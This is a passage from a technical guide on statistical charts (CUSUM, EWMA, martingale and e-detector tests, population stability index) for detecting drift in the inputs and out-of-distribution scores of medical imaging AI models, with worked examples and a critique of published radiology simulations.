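Together they reduce the average delay for δ = 1 from 44 days to about nine. Much of this gain comes from accepting more false alarms, which now occur every 92 days instead of every 370. A CUSUM chart with the same false-alarm rate would take about seven days.

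The last rule is also sensitive to errors in the centre line. With a perfect centre line, eight successive points fall on the same side by chance about once in 255 days. If the centre line comes from 20 baseline days, it is typically off by 0.22 standard deviations, and such a run occurs about once in 150 days. Bourazas considers the rules largely ad hoc and recommends moving-average or CUSUM charts for small shifts.

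### Exponentially weighted moving averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines all past days but gives recent ones more weight:

Eₙ = λzₙ + (1 − λ)Eₙ₋₁, with E₀ = 0.

With λ = 0.1, today has a weight of 10%, yesterday 9%, the day before 8.1%, and so on. On normal days, the variance of E settles at λ/(2 − λ), so the control limits are

±ρ√(λ / (2 − λ)).

According to Bourazas, λ = 0.1 requires ρ = 2.701 for one false alarm every 370 days. The limits are then ±0.62, much narrower than ±3 because averaging removes most of the noise.

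After a shift of δ, the expected value of E on the jth shifted day is δ(1 − (1 − λ)ʲ). For δ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this value passes 0.62 on the tenth day. A chart with a smaller λ detects small shifts sooner and large ones later. Common choices of λ are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the chart is a Shewhart chart.

The moving average can react slowly if it is low when the daily mean shifts up, or high when the daily mean shifts down. If E is −0.3 when the daily mean shifts up by one standard deviation, its expected value passes the limit on the 12th day instead of the 10th.

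### CUSUM charts

A plain running total of daily deviations would be a poor statistic because it wanders further from zero as time passes, even when nothing has changed. The CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, therefore subtracts a small allowance, k, each day and never lets the total fall below zero. A two-sided chart keeps one sum for increases and another for decreases:

Uₙ = max(0, Uₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k),

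Lₙ = max(0, Lₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k).

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a threshold, h. The table shows the calculation for seven days with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The daily mean shifts upwards on day 5.

| Day | z | Upper sum U | Lower sum L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
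| 7 | 2.3 | 4.2 (alarm) | 0 |

On day 5, for example, the upper sum is 0.3 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.7. The alarm comes on the third shifted day, although no z exceeds 3. The day after the relevant sum was last at zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. Here that estimate is day 3, which is two days too early.

The best k is half the shift that the hospital most wants to detect. Suppose z has mean 0 before the change and mean δ after it, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the second distribution explains a given z than the first, is

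−(z − δ)²/2 + z²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

The running sum of z − δ/2 therefore measures the accumulated evidence for a shift of δ. With k = 0.5, the chart works best for a shift of one standard deviation of the daily mean. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *E-detectors* that if the distributions before and after the change are both known, no rule with the same mean time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than this chart.

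The threshold h sets the false-alarm rate. Bourazas gives an approximation by Siegmund for a single sum:

mean time between false alarms ≈ (exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

For k = 0.5 and h = 4, this is 338 days. The false-alarm rates of the two sums add, so a two-sided chart gives one every 169 days. Raising h to 4.77 brings the average to 370 days, the same as for the three-standard-deviation rule. Replacing k with k − δ in the formula gives the average delay after a shift of δ. (If k = δ, the delay is b².)

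The next table compares the two rules for the X-ray hospital.

| Shift in the average score | In standard deviations of the daily mean | Average delay, single-day rule | Average delay, CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 4.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 224 days | 69 days |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 91 days | 18 days |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 18 days | 6 days |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 days | 3.6 days |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 days | 2.2 days |

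CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. Choosing k = 0.25 and h = 8 keeps the false-alarm rate about the same and shortens the delay for a shift of 0.05 to 49 days, but lengthens it to 7.5 days for a shift of 0.2. A hospital can also run both rules on the same daily means. With single-day limits at 3.5 standard deviations and h = 5, they give a false alarm together about every 380 days.

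CUSUM and EWMA charts perform almost equally well when tuned for the same shift, so the choice is largely one of convenience. In a comparison that Bourazas reproduces, with 200 days between false alarms and one-sided charts, the average delay for a shift of half a standard deviation is 19.3 days for CUSUM and 19.7 for EWMA. One advantage of CUSUM is that a run of low days cannot push the upper sum below zero and delay a later alarm.

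One very bad day can keep a CUSUM chart in alarm for weeks. If a routing error raises one day's mean score by 2.5, that day's z is about 18. The upper sum jumps to about 17 and then falls by about 0.5 a day, so it stays above the threshold for about 25 days. Staff should reset the sums to zero once they have found and fixed the cause.

CUSUM also needs an accurate expected mean, since any error in it enters the sum every day. With 60 baseline days, the expected mean is typically off by 0.13 standard deviations. An error of that size shortens the time between false alarms from 370 days to about 340 for the single-day rule, but to about 250 for CUSUM. A hospital with a short baseline should set h a little higher than the formula gives.

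### Tests of CUSUM in medical imaging

Zamzmi and colleagues chose CUSUM for daily OOD scores in radiology because moving-window methods tend to miss small, gradual shifts. Related work at the FDA provides the most detailed figures on how CUSUM behaves for medical AI, although it tracks performance rather than OOD scores. That work began with *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, a 2024 conference paper by Prathapan, Samala and colleagues.

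Three experiments each used 1,000 simulated series with a sudden change. In the first, daily values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean that fell from 0.86 to 0.83. In the second, the daily value was a small neural network's AUROC, which fell by the same amount when the network's input data changed.

The third experiment used mammograms from 12,800 patients without cancer, which were read by a cancer-detection model that had won a public competition. Each series had 100 exams a day, with 60 days of original images followed by 60 days of images smoothed by a noise-removing filter. The filter raised the model's specificity (the share of cancer-free exams it correctly called negative) from 0.837 to 0.876, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations.

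| Experiment | k | Average delay, h = 4 | Mean time between false alarms, h = 4 | Average delay, h = 5 | Mean time between false alarms, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal values | 0.6 | 26.5 days | 404 days | 37.2 days | 1,251 days |
| Normal values | 1 | 184 days | 8,197 days | 424 days | 62,519 days |
| AUROC | 0.6 | 25.7 days | 468 days | 39.4 days | 474 days |
| AUROC | 1 | 160 days | 1,038 days | 387 days | 9,935 days |
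| Mammograms | 0.5 | 3.1 days | 285 days | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| Mammograms | 1 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days | 8.9 days | no false alarms |

The delays with k = 1 are so long in the first two experiments because the allowance exceeded the shift, which was only 0.6 standard deviations. The sum therefore still tended to fall after the change, and the chart raised an alarm only after a chance run of extreme days. By Siegmund's formula, k = 0.3 and h = 7 would detect this shift in about 22 days, with about 360 days between false alarms.

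The delays agreed well with theory, but the false-alarm times were less predictable. Raising h from 4 to 5 tripled the time between false alarms for normal values with k = 0.6, but barely changed it for the AUROC. Prathapan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is a good reason to check a threshold on real baseline data before relying on a formula.

Estimating a mean time of 285 days from 60-day periods takes some care, because most periods end without a false alarm. Averaging only the periods that had one would give a figure below 60 days. Prathapan and colleagues instead used the estimator

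mean time between false alarms = (total days observed before a false alarm or the change) / (number of false alarms).

Suppose 190 of 1,000 periods have a false alarm, on day 30 on average, and the other 810 last the full 60 days. The estimate is (190 × 30 + 810 × 60) / 190 = 286 days. The estimate is unreliable when false alarms are very rare. The figure of 14,979 days must come from about four false alarms, since the experiment has at most 60,000 normal days. With no false alarms, the ratio is undefined, and the data support only a lower bound of about 20,000 days with 95% confidence.

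The mammography results are also better than theory predicts. For independent normal values, a two-sided chart with k = 0.5 gives a false alarm about every 170 days for h = 4 and every 470 days for h = 5. A hospital should plan on these shorter times.

In a later journal article, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, July 2026), CUSUM detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations in an average of five days, with 293 days between false alarms. With an average of 40 samples a day, suitable settings gave almost no false alarms in 60 days while keeping the delay short. The chart tracked the test negativity rate, the share of all exams that the model classifies as negative. This rate can be calculated without labels, so the chart is closer to OOD monitoring than the specificity chart was.

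The run-length calculations also apply to OOD scores, because they depend on the size of the shift in standard deviations, the distribution of the daily values and their independence, not on what the values measure. If a filter moves the mean OOD score by 1.5 standard deviations of the daily mean, CUSUM should detect it in about five days too. But these experiments cannot show how far a given change in the images would move an OOD score. The filter that changed specificity by 1.6 standard deviations might move the mean score by ten standard deviations or not at all. The mammography series also lacked ordinary day-to-day variation, which a hospital must include in s.

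The FDA group has released its method as free software. According to the FDA's *AIM-CU documentation*, the user enters an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the program calculates suitable CUSUM parameters and the expected delay for a given shift. It can then chart daily values from a file. It runs in a web browser, takes a few seconds and needs no special hardware. A hospital could load daily mean scores instead of a performance measure, after removing weekday effects. The accompanying notice does not guarantee reliability and says that using the program does not imply FDA endorsement.

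CUSUM can also monitor yes-or-no results, such as whether each score is above a very high threshold. Luis and colleagues did this for the findings reported by X-ray models, testing whether the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. If the expected probability of a positive result is p, the sum for doubled odds adds log(2/(1 + p)) for a positive and log(1/(1 + p)) for a negative. With p = 0.1, a positive adds 0.60 and a negative subtracts 0.095. Because p can vary with a patient's age and sex, no simple formula gives the alarm threshold.

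### Correlated days and skewed scores

CUSUM and EWMA charts give many more false alarms if high days tend to follow high days. Bourazas reports that, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, a one-sided CUSUM chart designed for an average of 200 days between false alarms averages only 38. For an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1, the average falls from 202 days to 28. The single-day rule is less affected by this correlation. If s comes from the observed spread of a long baseline, each normal day still has a 0.27% chance of an alarm, though the alarms tend to cluster.

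The standard remedy is to chart the part of each day's value that the previous day does not predict. If φ is the correlation between neighbouring days, and correlation falls geometrically with the gap between days, this residual is

rₙ = zₙ − φzₙ₋₁.

The residuals are approximately independent, so the usual thresholds apply again. However, they also contain less of a lasting shift. After the first day, a shift of δ raises their mean by only δ(1 − φ), while their standard deviation is √(1 − φ²). In standard deviations of the residual, the shift is therefore

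δ√((1 − φ) / (1 + φ)).

With φ = 0.5, a shift of 1 becomes 0.58, and the average delay of the CUSUM chart (k = 0.5, h = 4.77) rises from about 10 days to about 25. A hospital can instead keep charting z and raise h until simulations based on its own baseline give an acceptable false-alarm rate. Detection takes longer either way, because correlated days provide less information.

Correlation is also the reason to chart daily means instead of individual scores. CUSUM would detect a shift sooner by updating after every score if the scores were independent, but images from the same day share that day's harmless deviation. With t = 0.1 and 100 images a day, this shared deviation doubles the variance of the day's total, so a threshold that assumes independent scores would be too low.

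Skewed scores are a smaller problem for charts that combine many days, because summing over days removes much of the skewness left in the daily means. Prathapan and colleagues found in 2026 that CUSUM can be robust to non-normal data when tuned for small shifts, and Bourazas reports the same for EWMA charts with a small λ. A chart tuned for large shifts depends more on the tails of the distribution. Larger daily batches do not help if the day-to-day variation is skewed, for instance because many unusual patients arrive on a few days a year. In that case, the threshold should come from the baseline data.

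A CUSUM chart of the mean can also raise an alarm when only the spread of the daily means increases. If their standard deviation doubles while their average stays the same, the one-sided chart with 200 days between false alarms raises an alarm after about 15 days.

### Tests that allow for repeated checking

The charts so far compare each day with a fixed baseline. A change-point test instead compares the data before and after every possible date of change. The method that Ackerman and colleagues used repeats these comparisons at each step and keeps the largest difference. Its alarm threshold rises as the number of possible dates grows, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at each step constant.

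They tested this on the confidence of a classifier trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits. After 1,000 images of familiar digits, they mixed in images of the missing one. With a target of 5%, a test for any change in the distribution of confidence raised a false alarm in close to 5% of series, and a test for a change in the mean in about 10%. Repeated t-tests without rising thresholds raised false alarms far more often, and the version that tried every split almost always raised one before the change. The change-point tests missed few changes, but took longest to detect them when the missing digit appeared gradually or made up only a quarter of the images. These results are good evidence for adjusting the thresholds, but weaker evidence about how the tests would perform in hospitals, because the familiar images came from an unchanging pool.

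Many drift detectors have weaker guarantees than this. ADWIN, a popular detector that adjusts the length of its window, limits the chance of a false alarm within one window, but *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that false alarms still accumulate as the stream goes on.

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often someone looks at it. The usual construction is a gamble against the claim that nothing has changed. Let p be the fraction of reference scores at or below the new score. If nothing has changed, p is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each score by

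1 + η(p − ½),

where η is a bet chosen before seeing the score. With η = 1, a score at the 90th percentile multiplies the money by 1.4, and one at the 10th percentile multiplies it by 0.6. With no change, the expected amount stays at 1, which makes the sequence a martingale. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

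In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran two monitors of this general kind on a simulated aircraft that steers by camera, one for the images and one for the outputs. Each used a neural network to guess whether two samples came from the same distribution, and bet that the guess would be right. The monitors detected added image noise after 15 samples on average and a new airport after 22, compared with 38 and 63 for an older martingale method. With their betting rule, even an unbroken run of correct guesses takes 13 samples to reach 100 units, so the shift to noisy images must have been very easy to recognise. Detecting a subtler shift, such as a slightly older patient population at a hospital, should take much longer.

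The reference scores are only a sample, so p is not exactly uniform, and a gambler could profit from the sampling error alone. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on an earlier method that charges a fee on every bet to cancel this profit. In its simplest form, the fee is proportional to

ε = √(ln 40 / (2m))

for m reference values and 95% confidence that the fee is large enough. With 60 baseline days as the reference set for daily means, ε is 0.175. The gambler then makes money on average only if the shift exceeds about 0.64 standard deviations of the daily mean. With 250 baseline days, the minimum is about 0.31. Smaller shifts may never trigger an alarm.

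The test takes longer than CUSUM to detect even large shifts. With a 60-day reference set and α = 5%, it needs at least ten days on average to detect a shift of two standard deviations, even if the gambler starts betting on the day of the shift. CUSUM with a false alarm every 370 days needs about four.

The delay also depends on how long the monitor has been running. Liu and colleagues prove that for any test with this kind of guarantee, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift. The earlier method's delay grew much faster because its bets kept losing money before the shift. After 4,000 normal observations, its typical delay was about nine times as long. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among gamblers who begin at different times, so one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their method detected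 shifts two to five times faster than the older ones.

The guarantee assumes that normal observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. If a hospital applies the test to individual images, harmless day-to-day variation violates this assumption, and the test may raise an alarm because of a busy weekend. Testing daily averages avoids this problem but leaves few reference values. An anytime-valid test is most useful when a single false alarm would be very disruptive, such as when an alarm automatically withdraws the model from use.

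E-detectors give a weaker guarantee, that the mean time between false alarms will be at least a chosen value. The method of Shin and colleagues starts a new e-process, a running measure of the evidence for a change, every day. The detector M combines these so that, with no change, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of days elapsed by then. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 370, the expected time to a false alarm is therefore at least 370 days. The data need not follow a normal distribution or any other known one.

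The threshold is conservative because it comes from an inequality, not from the actual distribution. For a one-sided CUSUM chart designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation in normal data, the guaranteed threshold for 370 days is h = ln 370 = 5.9, while the exact one is 4.1. Using the guaranteed threshold raises the average delay from about 8.5 days to 12. The guarantee also requires each day's bet to be fair given all the previous days, so it doesn't cover dependence in which a high daily average makes another more likely.

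### Many charts at once

The simplest way to control false alarms across many charts is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate among them. For fifty charts to give one false alarm every 370 days in total, each may give one only every 18,500 days. Single-day limits must then widen from 3 to about 4.04 standard deviations. This raises the average delay in detecting a shift of three standard deviations from 2 days to nearly 7, and a shift of one standard deviation from 44 days to more than two years. Singh also reports that the correction made some drift detectors less sensitive.

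The delay increases much less with CUSUM. Raising h from 4.77 to 8.66 gives the same protection, and the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift rises from 10 days to 18. This is because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. If the hospital can accept one false alarm a month across all fifty charts, h = 6.15 is enough, and the delay is about 13 days.

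Another approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, to a chosen level q. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a single day's charts. It sorts their K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times q/K, and raises an alarm for that chart and all those before it. With q = 5% and fifty charts, a chart that shifts alone needs a p-value of at most 0.001 to raise an alarm, but if ten shift together, 0.01 is enough for each. This helps when a new referral contract affects many clinics at once. However, on a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so q = 5% allows false alarms on about one day in 20. To limit them to one day a year, a hospital needs q = 0.27%.

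Limiting the false discovery rate over the whole life of the monitor is harder. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that the thresholds then have to rise over time, so a late change can take very long to detect. It describes a compromise called error over patience, which allows the error to grow with the expected time until the alarm. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) achieves this by running one e-detector per chart and applying a multiple-testing rule to the e-detectors' values each day. For most hospitals, it is easier to set up and explain one CUSUM chart per site, using a higher h.

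## Testing the monitor on simulated days

The false-alarm rates and delays in the previous sections assume an accurate baseline, independent days and roughly normally distributed daily means. A hospital can check how far its data depart from these assumptions by running the finished monitor on simulated days made up of images it chooses. It can replay normal days to measure the false-alarm rate, then add known numbers of unusual images to measure the detection delay.

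### Replaying normal days

The replay should use different days from those used to set the limits, because limits fit the days they were set on better than they fit new data. With 120 normal days, for example, the hospital can set the centre line and limits on the first 60 and run the monitor on the other 60. The replay should include every step of the live system, including weekday adjustments, the minimum image count and the rule for resetting a CUSUM chart.

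A 60-day replay can reveal a badly set chart, but it is too short to confirm that a chart is set well. If the mean time between false alarms is T days, the chance of seeing none in 60 days is about exp(−60/T), which is 5% when T is 20. A replay with no false alarms is therefore good evidence only that they average more than 20 days apart. By the same standard, confirming an average of 370 days would take about 1,100 days without a false alarm, or three years.

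The hospital can resample the same data by drawing whole days at random, with replacement, and joining them into a series of perhaps 10,000 days. Each simulated day keeps the real day's mix of patients, repeat images and harmless deviation from the average. If scores depend on the weekday, simulated Mondays should come from real Mondays. If neighbouring days resemble each other, the hospital can draw whole weeks instead, which preserves the correlation except where two weeks join.

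Shuffling individual images between days underestimates the false alarm rate, because it removes the day-to-day variation. In the running example, limits that seem to give one false alarm a year on shuffled days would give one a month on real days.

Resampling the patients within each day has the opposite fault, because it adds more sampling noise to the noise already in that day. The variance of the daily mean becomes t² + 2σ²/n, or 0.03 instead of 0.02, so the simulated means spread 22% too widely. Leaving each day intact is better. If the hospital has to build days of a different size, it should at least draw whole patients with all their images, since drawing single slices would overstate the effective sample size.

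Day resampling can't produce a daily mean more extreme than any in the baseline. If none of 60 baseline means crosses the limit, a simulated single-day chart will never raise an alarm, however long the series. If one does cross, the estimated alarm rate jumps to one in 60. The problem is smaller for CUSUM charts because they add up several days, and resampling puts those days in new orders. For the single-day rule, a threshold based on the normal distribution is usually more reliable than a resampled one, provided the baseline has been checked for skewness.

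### Injecting unusual inputs

A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, so the hospital also has to measure how often the monitor detects a change. For this test, the hospital needs a few hundred examples of a change it cares about, such as children's X-rays or images from a new scanner.

1. Resample normal days into a series, with perhaps 60 days before the shift and at least 60 after it.
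2. From the first shifted day onwards, replace a fraction e of each day's images with unusual ones. Replacing images instead of adding them keeps n the same.
3. Run the monitor and record the number of days from the start of the shift to the first alarm. An alarm before the shift counts as false.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times with new random draws, then do the same for other values of e.
5. Plot the average delay against e, with one curve for each alarm rule, and write each rule's false-alarm rate beside its curve.

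A thousand runs are enough to estimate the single-day rule's average delay to within about 6%, because the standard deviation of its delays is about equal to their average. If unusual images score D = 5 standard deviations higher than normal ones, replacing a fraction e = 4% of the images with unusual ones raises the daily mean by eD = 0.2 standard deviations. According to the earlier formulas, the simulation should then give average delays of about 18 days for the single-day rule and 6 for CUSUM. A large discrepancy suggests correlated days, skewed scores or a mistake in the code.

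Some runs will end before the monitor raises an alarm, and leaving them out of the average delay makes the monitor look faster than it is. If the shifted period lasts 30 days and the true average delay is 18 days, about 18% of runs will end without an alarm, and the average delay over the rest will be only 11 days. The hospital should extend the shifted period until nearly every run has an alarm, or report the median delay and the share of runs without an alarm.

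How unusual images are spread across days also matters. If each image independently has a 4% chance of being unusual, a day of 100 images will contain fewer than three or more than five of them 44% of the time, so a simulation that puts exactly four in every day varies too little. Unusual CT slices are even more clustered, because a scan processed in the wrong orientation may bring 40 bad slices at once and none for the next nine days. The average share over the ten days is still 4%, but the chart will show one large spike instead of a small lasting shift. Replacing whole scans rather than scattered slices reproduces this clustering.

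### A radiology simulation with 100 images a day

Zamzmi and colleagues ran an injection test of this kind. Each simulation had 100 images a day for 60 days. The monitor charted the daily mean of the images' cosine similarity to the average training image. For the first 30 days, between 0% and 1% of images were unusual. The share then rose to 3–5% in the CT simulation and 2–4% in the chest X-ray simulation.

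The normal CT images were axial slices, which cut across the body horizontally, and the unusual ones were slices in the other two directions. The network that produced the features had been trained on labelled examples of both kinds, so it had already learned to tell them apart. The X-ray test was harder in this respect because its network had learned only to separate healthy chest X-rays from abnormal ones, and the unusual images were CT, MRI and ultrasound images and X-rays of bones.

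Before simulating days, Zamzmi and colleagues tested single images. They flagged any image whose similarity was more than three standard deviations from the training average. On CT scans, this flagged 98.5% of the unusual images (sensitivity) and left 88.4% of the normal ones unflagged (specificity). On chest X-rays, sensitivity was 98.4% and specificity was 99.1%.

The article reports the CT specificity as 0.884 in its tables but 0.848 in its text. The second figure is probably right, since an earlier preprint by Zamzmi and colleagues also reports 0.848, and 0.884 is the upper end of the table's confidence interval. The calculations below use 0.884, the more favourable value.

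Even that figure means the limits flagged 11.6% of normal CT images, whereas limits at three standard deviations exclude only 0.27% of a normal distribution. If the new images' scores were normally distributed with the same average as the training images' scores, their standard deviation would have to be 1.9 times as large to produce this rate. Limits taken from training images would be expected to flag too many new images, as discussed earlier, although heavy tails could also contribute.

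On the daily chart of CT averages, the three-standard-deviation rule first raised an alarm on day 34, the fourth day of the shift. Most later points came close to the lower limit without crossing it. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the shift began. For chest X-rays, several daily averages approached the single-day limit, while CUSUM detected the change on the first shifted day.

Each of these delays comes from one simulated series, which is very little evidence. If a single-day rule takes four days to raise an alarm in one run, the 95% confidence interval for its average delay runs from 1.4 days to five months. The preprint describes the same CT simulation but reports the first alarm on day 37, with the following days well within the limits. It also gives CUSUM results for several values of the allowance k.

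| k | Delay for CT | Delay for chest X-rays | False alarms in either task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 days | 1 day | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 days | 2 days | 0 |
| 0.50 | 4 days | 2 days | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 days | 2 days | 0 |

The delays grow with k, as they should for a small shift. The column of zeros means there were no false alarms in 30 normal days, which only makes it likely that false alarms come less often than once every ten days. The average delays that Prathapan and colleagues report for CUSUM are better evidence of how quickly such a chart detects a shift, though they are for a different statistic.

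### Did averaging hide the unusual images?

Daily averaging partly explains the single-day chart's poor performance, since 4% of images can move the mean by only 0.04D. Zamzmi and colleagues give this explanation, saying that averaging tended to obscure the unusual scores. But CUSUM detected both changes within days using the same daily averages, so averaging can't have removed the information.

The limits are a more likely cause. According to the article, they came from the spread of single-image scores, which makes them ten times too wide for the mean of 100 independent images.

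On a day with 4% unusual images, the expected mean would reach the correct limit if those images scored 7.5 standard deviations from normal. To reach the limit as described, they would have to score 75 standard deviations away. For chest X-rays, with 3% unusual images, the figures are 10 and 100.

The article's text does not settle exactly which limits its chart used. The figure of 75 standard deviations seems to imply that the chart can't have used the limits in the text, because the CT averages came close to the lower limit and once crossed it. But that figure is possible. The network had learned to separate the two kinds of slice, so it may have placed the axial training images so close together that their standard deviation was tiny.

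The CUSUM settings are ambiguous too. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so if 5% of a day's images are unusual, they can lower the daily mean by at most 0.1. An allowance of 0.5 in those units would absorb any shift in the simulation. The allowances must therefore be multiples of some standard deviation, but the article does not specify whether it is the standard deviation of single-image scores or of daily means. The journal version also has an error in its alarm rule. The lower sum never rises above zero, yet the printed rule raises an alarm only when that sum exceeds a positive threshold. The alarm should come when the sum falls below −h.

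The experiment does not fairly test a single-day chart of averages. A fair test would set both the single-day limits and the CUSUM threshold from the spread of normal daily means, adjust them until their false-alarm rates matched, and then compare detection delays over many runs.

### Counting flagged images instead

If averaging did hide the unusual images, the obvious alternative would be to count how many images a day fall outside the single-image limits. The reported rates are enough to predict how well this would work. With 100 images a day, a fraction e of them unusual,

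expected number flagged = 100 × [(1 − e)(1 − specificity) + e × sensitivity].

The table applies this formula to the middle of each range, so e rises from 0.5% to 4% for CT and from 0.5% to 3% for chest X-rays. It also includes a third task, in which children's X-rays rise to 3–5% of an otherwise adult stream. The last column divides the increase by the standard deviation of the daily count before the shift, assuming the images are independent.

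| Unusual images | Normal images flagged | Unusual images flagged | Flagged per day before | Flagged per day after | Increase in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-axial CT slices | 11.6% | 98.5% | 12.0 | 15.1 | 0.9 |
| Other image types among chest X-rays | 0.9% | 98.4% | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Children's X-rays among adults' | 14.9% | 85.4% | 15.3 | 17.7 | 0.7 |

Counting flagged images works fairly well for chest X-rays. An alarm that goes off when six or more images are flagged in a day would be false about once a year. It would have a nearly 20% chance of going off on each shifted day, so the average delay would be about five days. The daily mean score would do better only if unusual images scored more than about eight standard deviations from normal ones.

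For CT, the rise from 12 to 15 flagged slices a day is within ordinary noise, even though the monitor catches almost every unusual slice. The limits also flag 11 or 12 normal slices a day by mistake, and that number varies enough to hide the 3.5 extra unusual ones. The mean works better than the count for CT once D exceeds about 2.7.

When unusual images are rare, wrongly flagging normal images matters more than missing unusual ones. Zamzmi and colleagues compared their method with one-class classification, in which a network learns to enclose normal images in a small region. On CT, one-class classification caught 87.2% of unusual slices and passed 92.4% of normal ones. A daily count based on it would rise from 8.0 to 10.8, or 1.0 standard deviations, which is slightly better than their own method despite the lower sensitivity.

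The fix for CT is a stricter threshold, set on normal images that the network did not train on. If this threshold flagged 1% of normal slices and still caught 90% of unusual ones, the expected count of flagged slices would rise from 1.4 to 4.6, or 2.6 standard deviations. This is plausible because most unusual slices lie far from the average in the article's plot of individual scores.

None of this matters when all the images come from a new source. Zamzmi and colleagues also set limits on American chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The limits flagged 85% of the Spanish images and 17% of the normal ones. At 100 images a day, a complete switch to the new source would raise the daily count of flagged images from about 17 to 85, and any sensible chart would detect the change at once.

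### False alarms before the children's X-rays arrived

In the simulation with children's X-rays, CUSUM detected the change quickly but also raised several false alarms during the 30 normal days before it. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest the wide age range was partly responsible. The children were up to 18 years old, and some of their X-rays looked very similar to adult ones.

Children's images that resemble adult ones would delay detection after the shift, so they do not explain why the chart crossed its threshold when almost all the images were from adults. A mismatch between the limits and new adult images is a more likely cause. The limits flagged 14.9% of normal images in this task, and if new adult X-rays score slightly further from the reference than the training images did, the CUSUM accumulates that error every day.

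Specificity was 0.991 in one X-ray task and 0.851 in the other. This is puzzling because specificity depends only on the normal images, the features and the limits, and both tasks treated adult chest X-rays as normal. The article does not report what differed.

The preprint suggests that a larger k might have reduced the false alarms. This would work if k exceeded the error in the centre line, but it would also make the chart less sensitive to small shifts. Replaying adult images not used in training would have revealed the error before the test, and a new centre line would have removed it without reducing sensitivity.

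Zamzmi and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the simulation. The days were artificial, and the CT collection did not identify patients, so the simulation had to treat the slices as independent. A real hospital's daily means would vary more.

### The population stability index

Many monitoring systems use the population stability index (PSI) in place of a mean. It comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers resemble those on whom they built a credit model. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name to a 1994 book by Lewis. To calculate the index, one divides the range of scores into B bins and compares the share of new inputs in each bin, pᵢ, with the reference share, qᵢ:

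PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Every term is zero or positive, so changes in different bins can't cancel out. If one bin's share rises from 10% to 15% while another's falls from 10% to 5%, the index is 0.020 + 0.035 = 0.055. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 deserves some investigation, and one above 0.25 signals a substantial change.

These thresholds ignore the number of inputs, and Potgieter and colleagues argue that they therefore cause too many alarms in small samples and too few in large ones. The reason is that sampling noise always pushes the index up. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk*, give its approximate distribution when nothing has changed, for n new inputs and m reference inputs:

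PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²,

where χ² is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is B − 1. This gives the average of 9/n used earlier for ten bins and a very large reference set. Their simulation with 500 inputs gave an average of 0.0183, compared with 9/500 = 0.018. (A reference sample of 500 would double the predicted value, so the simulation presumably held the reference shares fixed.)

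The opposite error appears in large samples. For two normal distributions with the same spread and means d standard deviations apart, the true index is about d². A shift of 0.3 standard deviations therefore gives an index of about 0.09, which is below a threshold of 0.2 regardless of the number of images. The same shift moves the daily mean of 10,000 images by 30 standard errors.

A better threshold depends on n. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues describe how to find one by simulation. The simulation repeatedly draws samples of size n from the reference shares, calculates the index for each, and takes a high percentile of the results as the threshold. For ten equal bins, the chi-square approximation gives a threshold of about 25/n for one false alarm every 370 days, which is 0.25 for 100 images and 0.025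 for 1,000.

This corrects the effect of sample size, but not the lack of day-to-day variation, since every simulated sample comes from the same shares. Replaying whole days fixes both. Even with the right threshold, the index detects changes in the mean poorly. With 100 images a day and only sampling noise, a shift of 0.3 has about a 15% chance of pushing the index over its threshold each day, compared with 50% for the mean.

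### Thirty simulated days without a change

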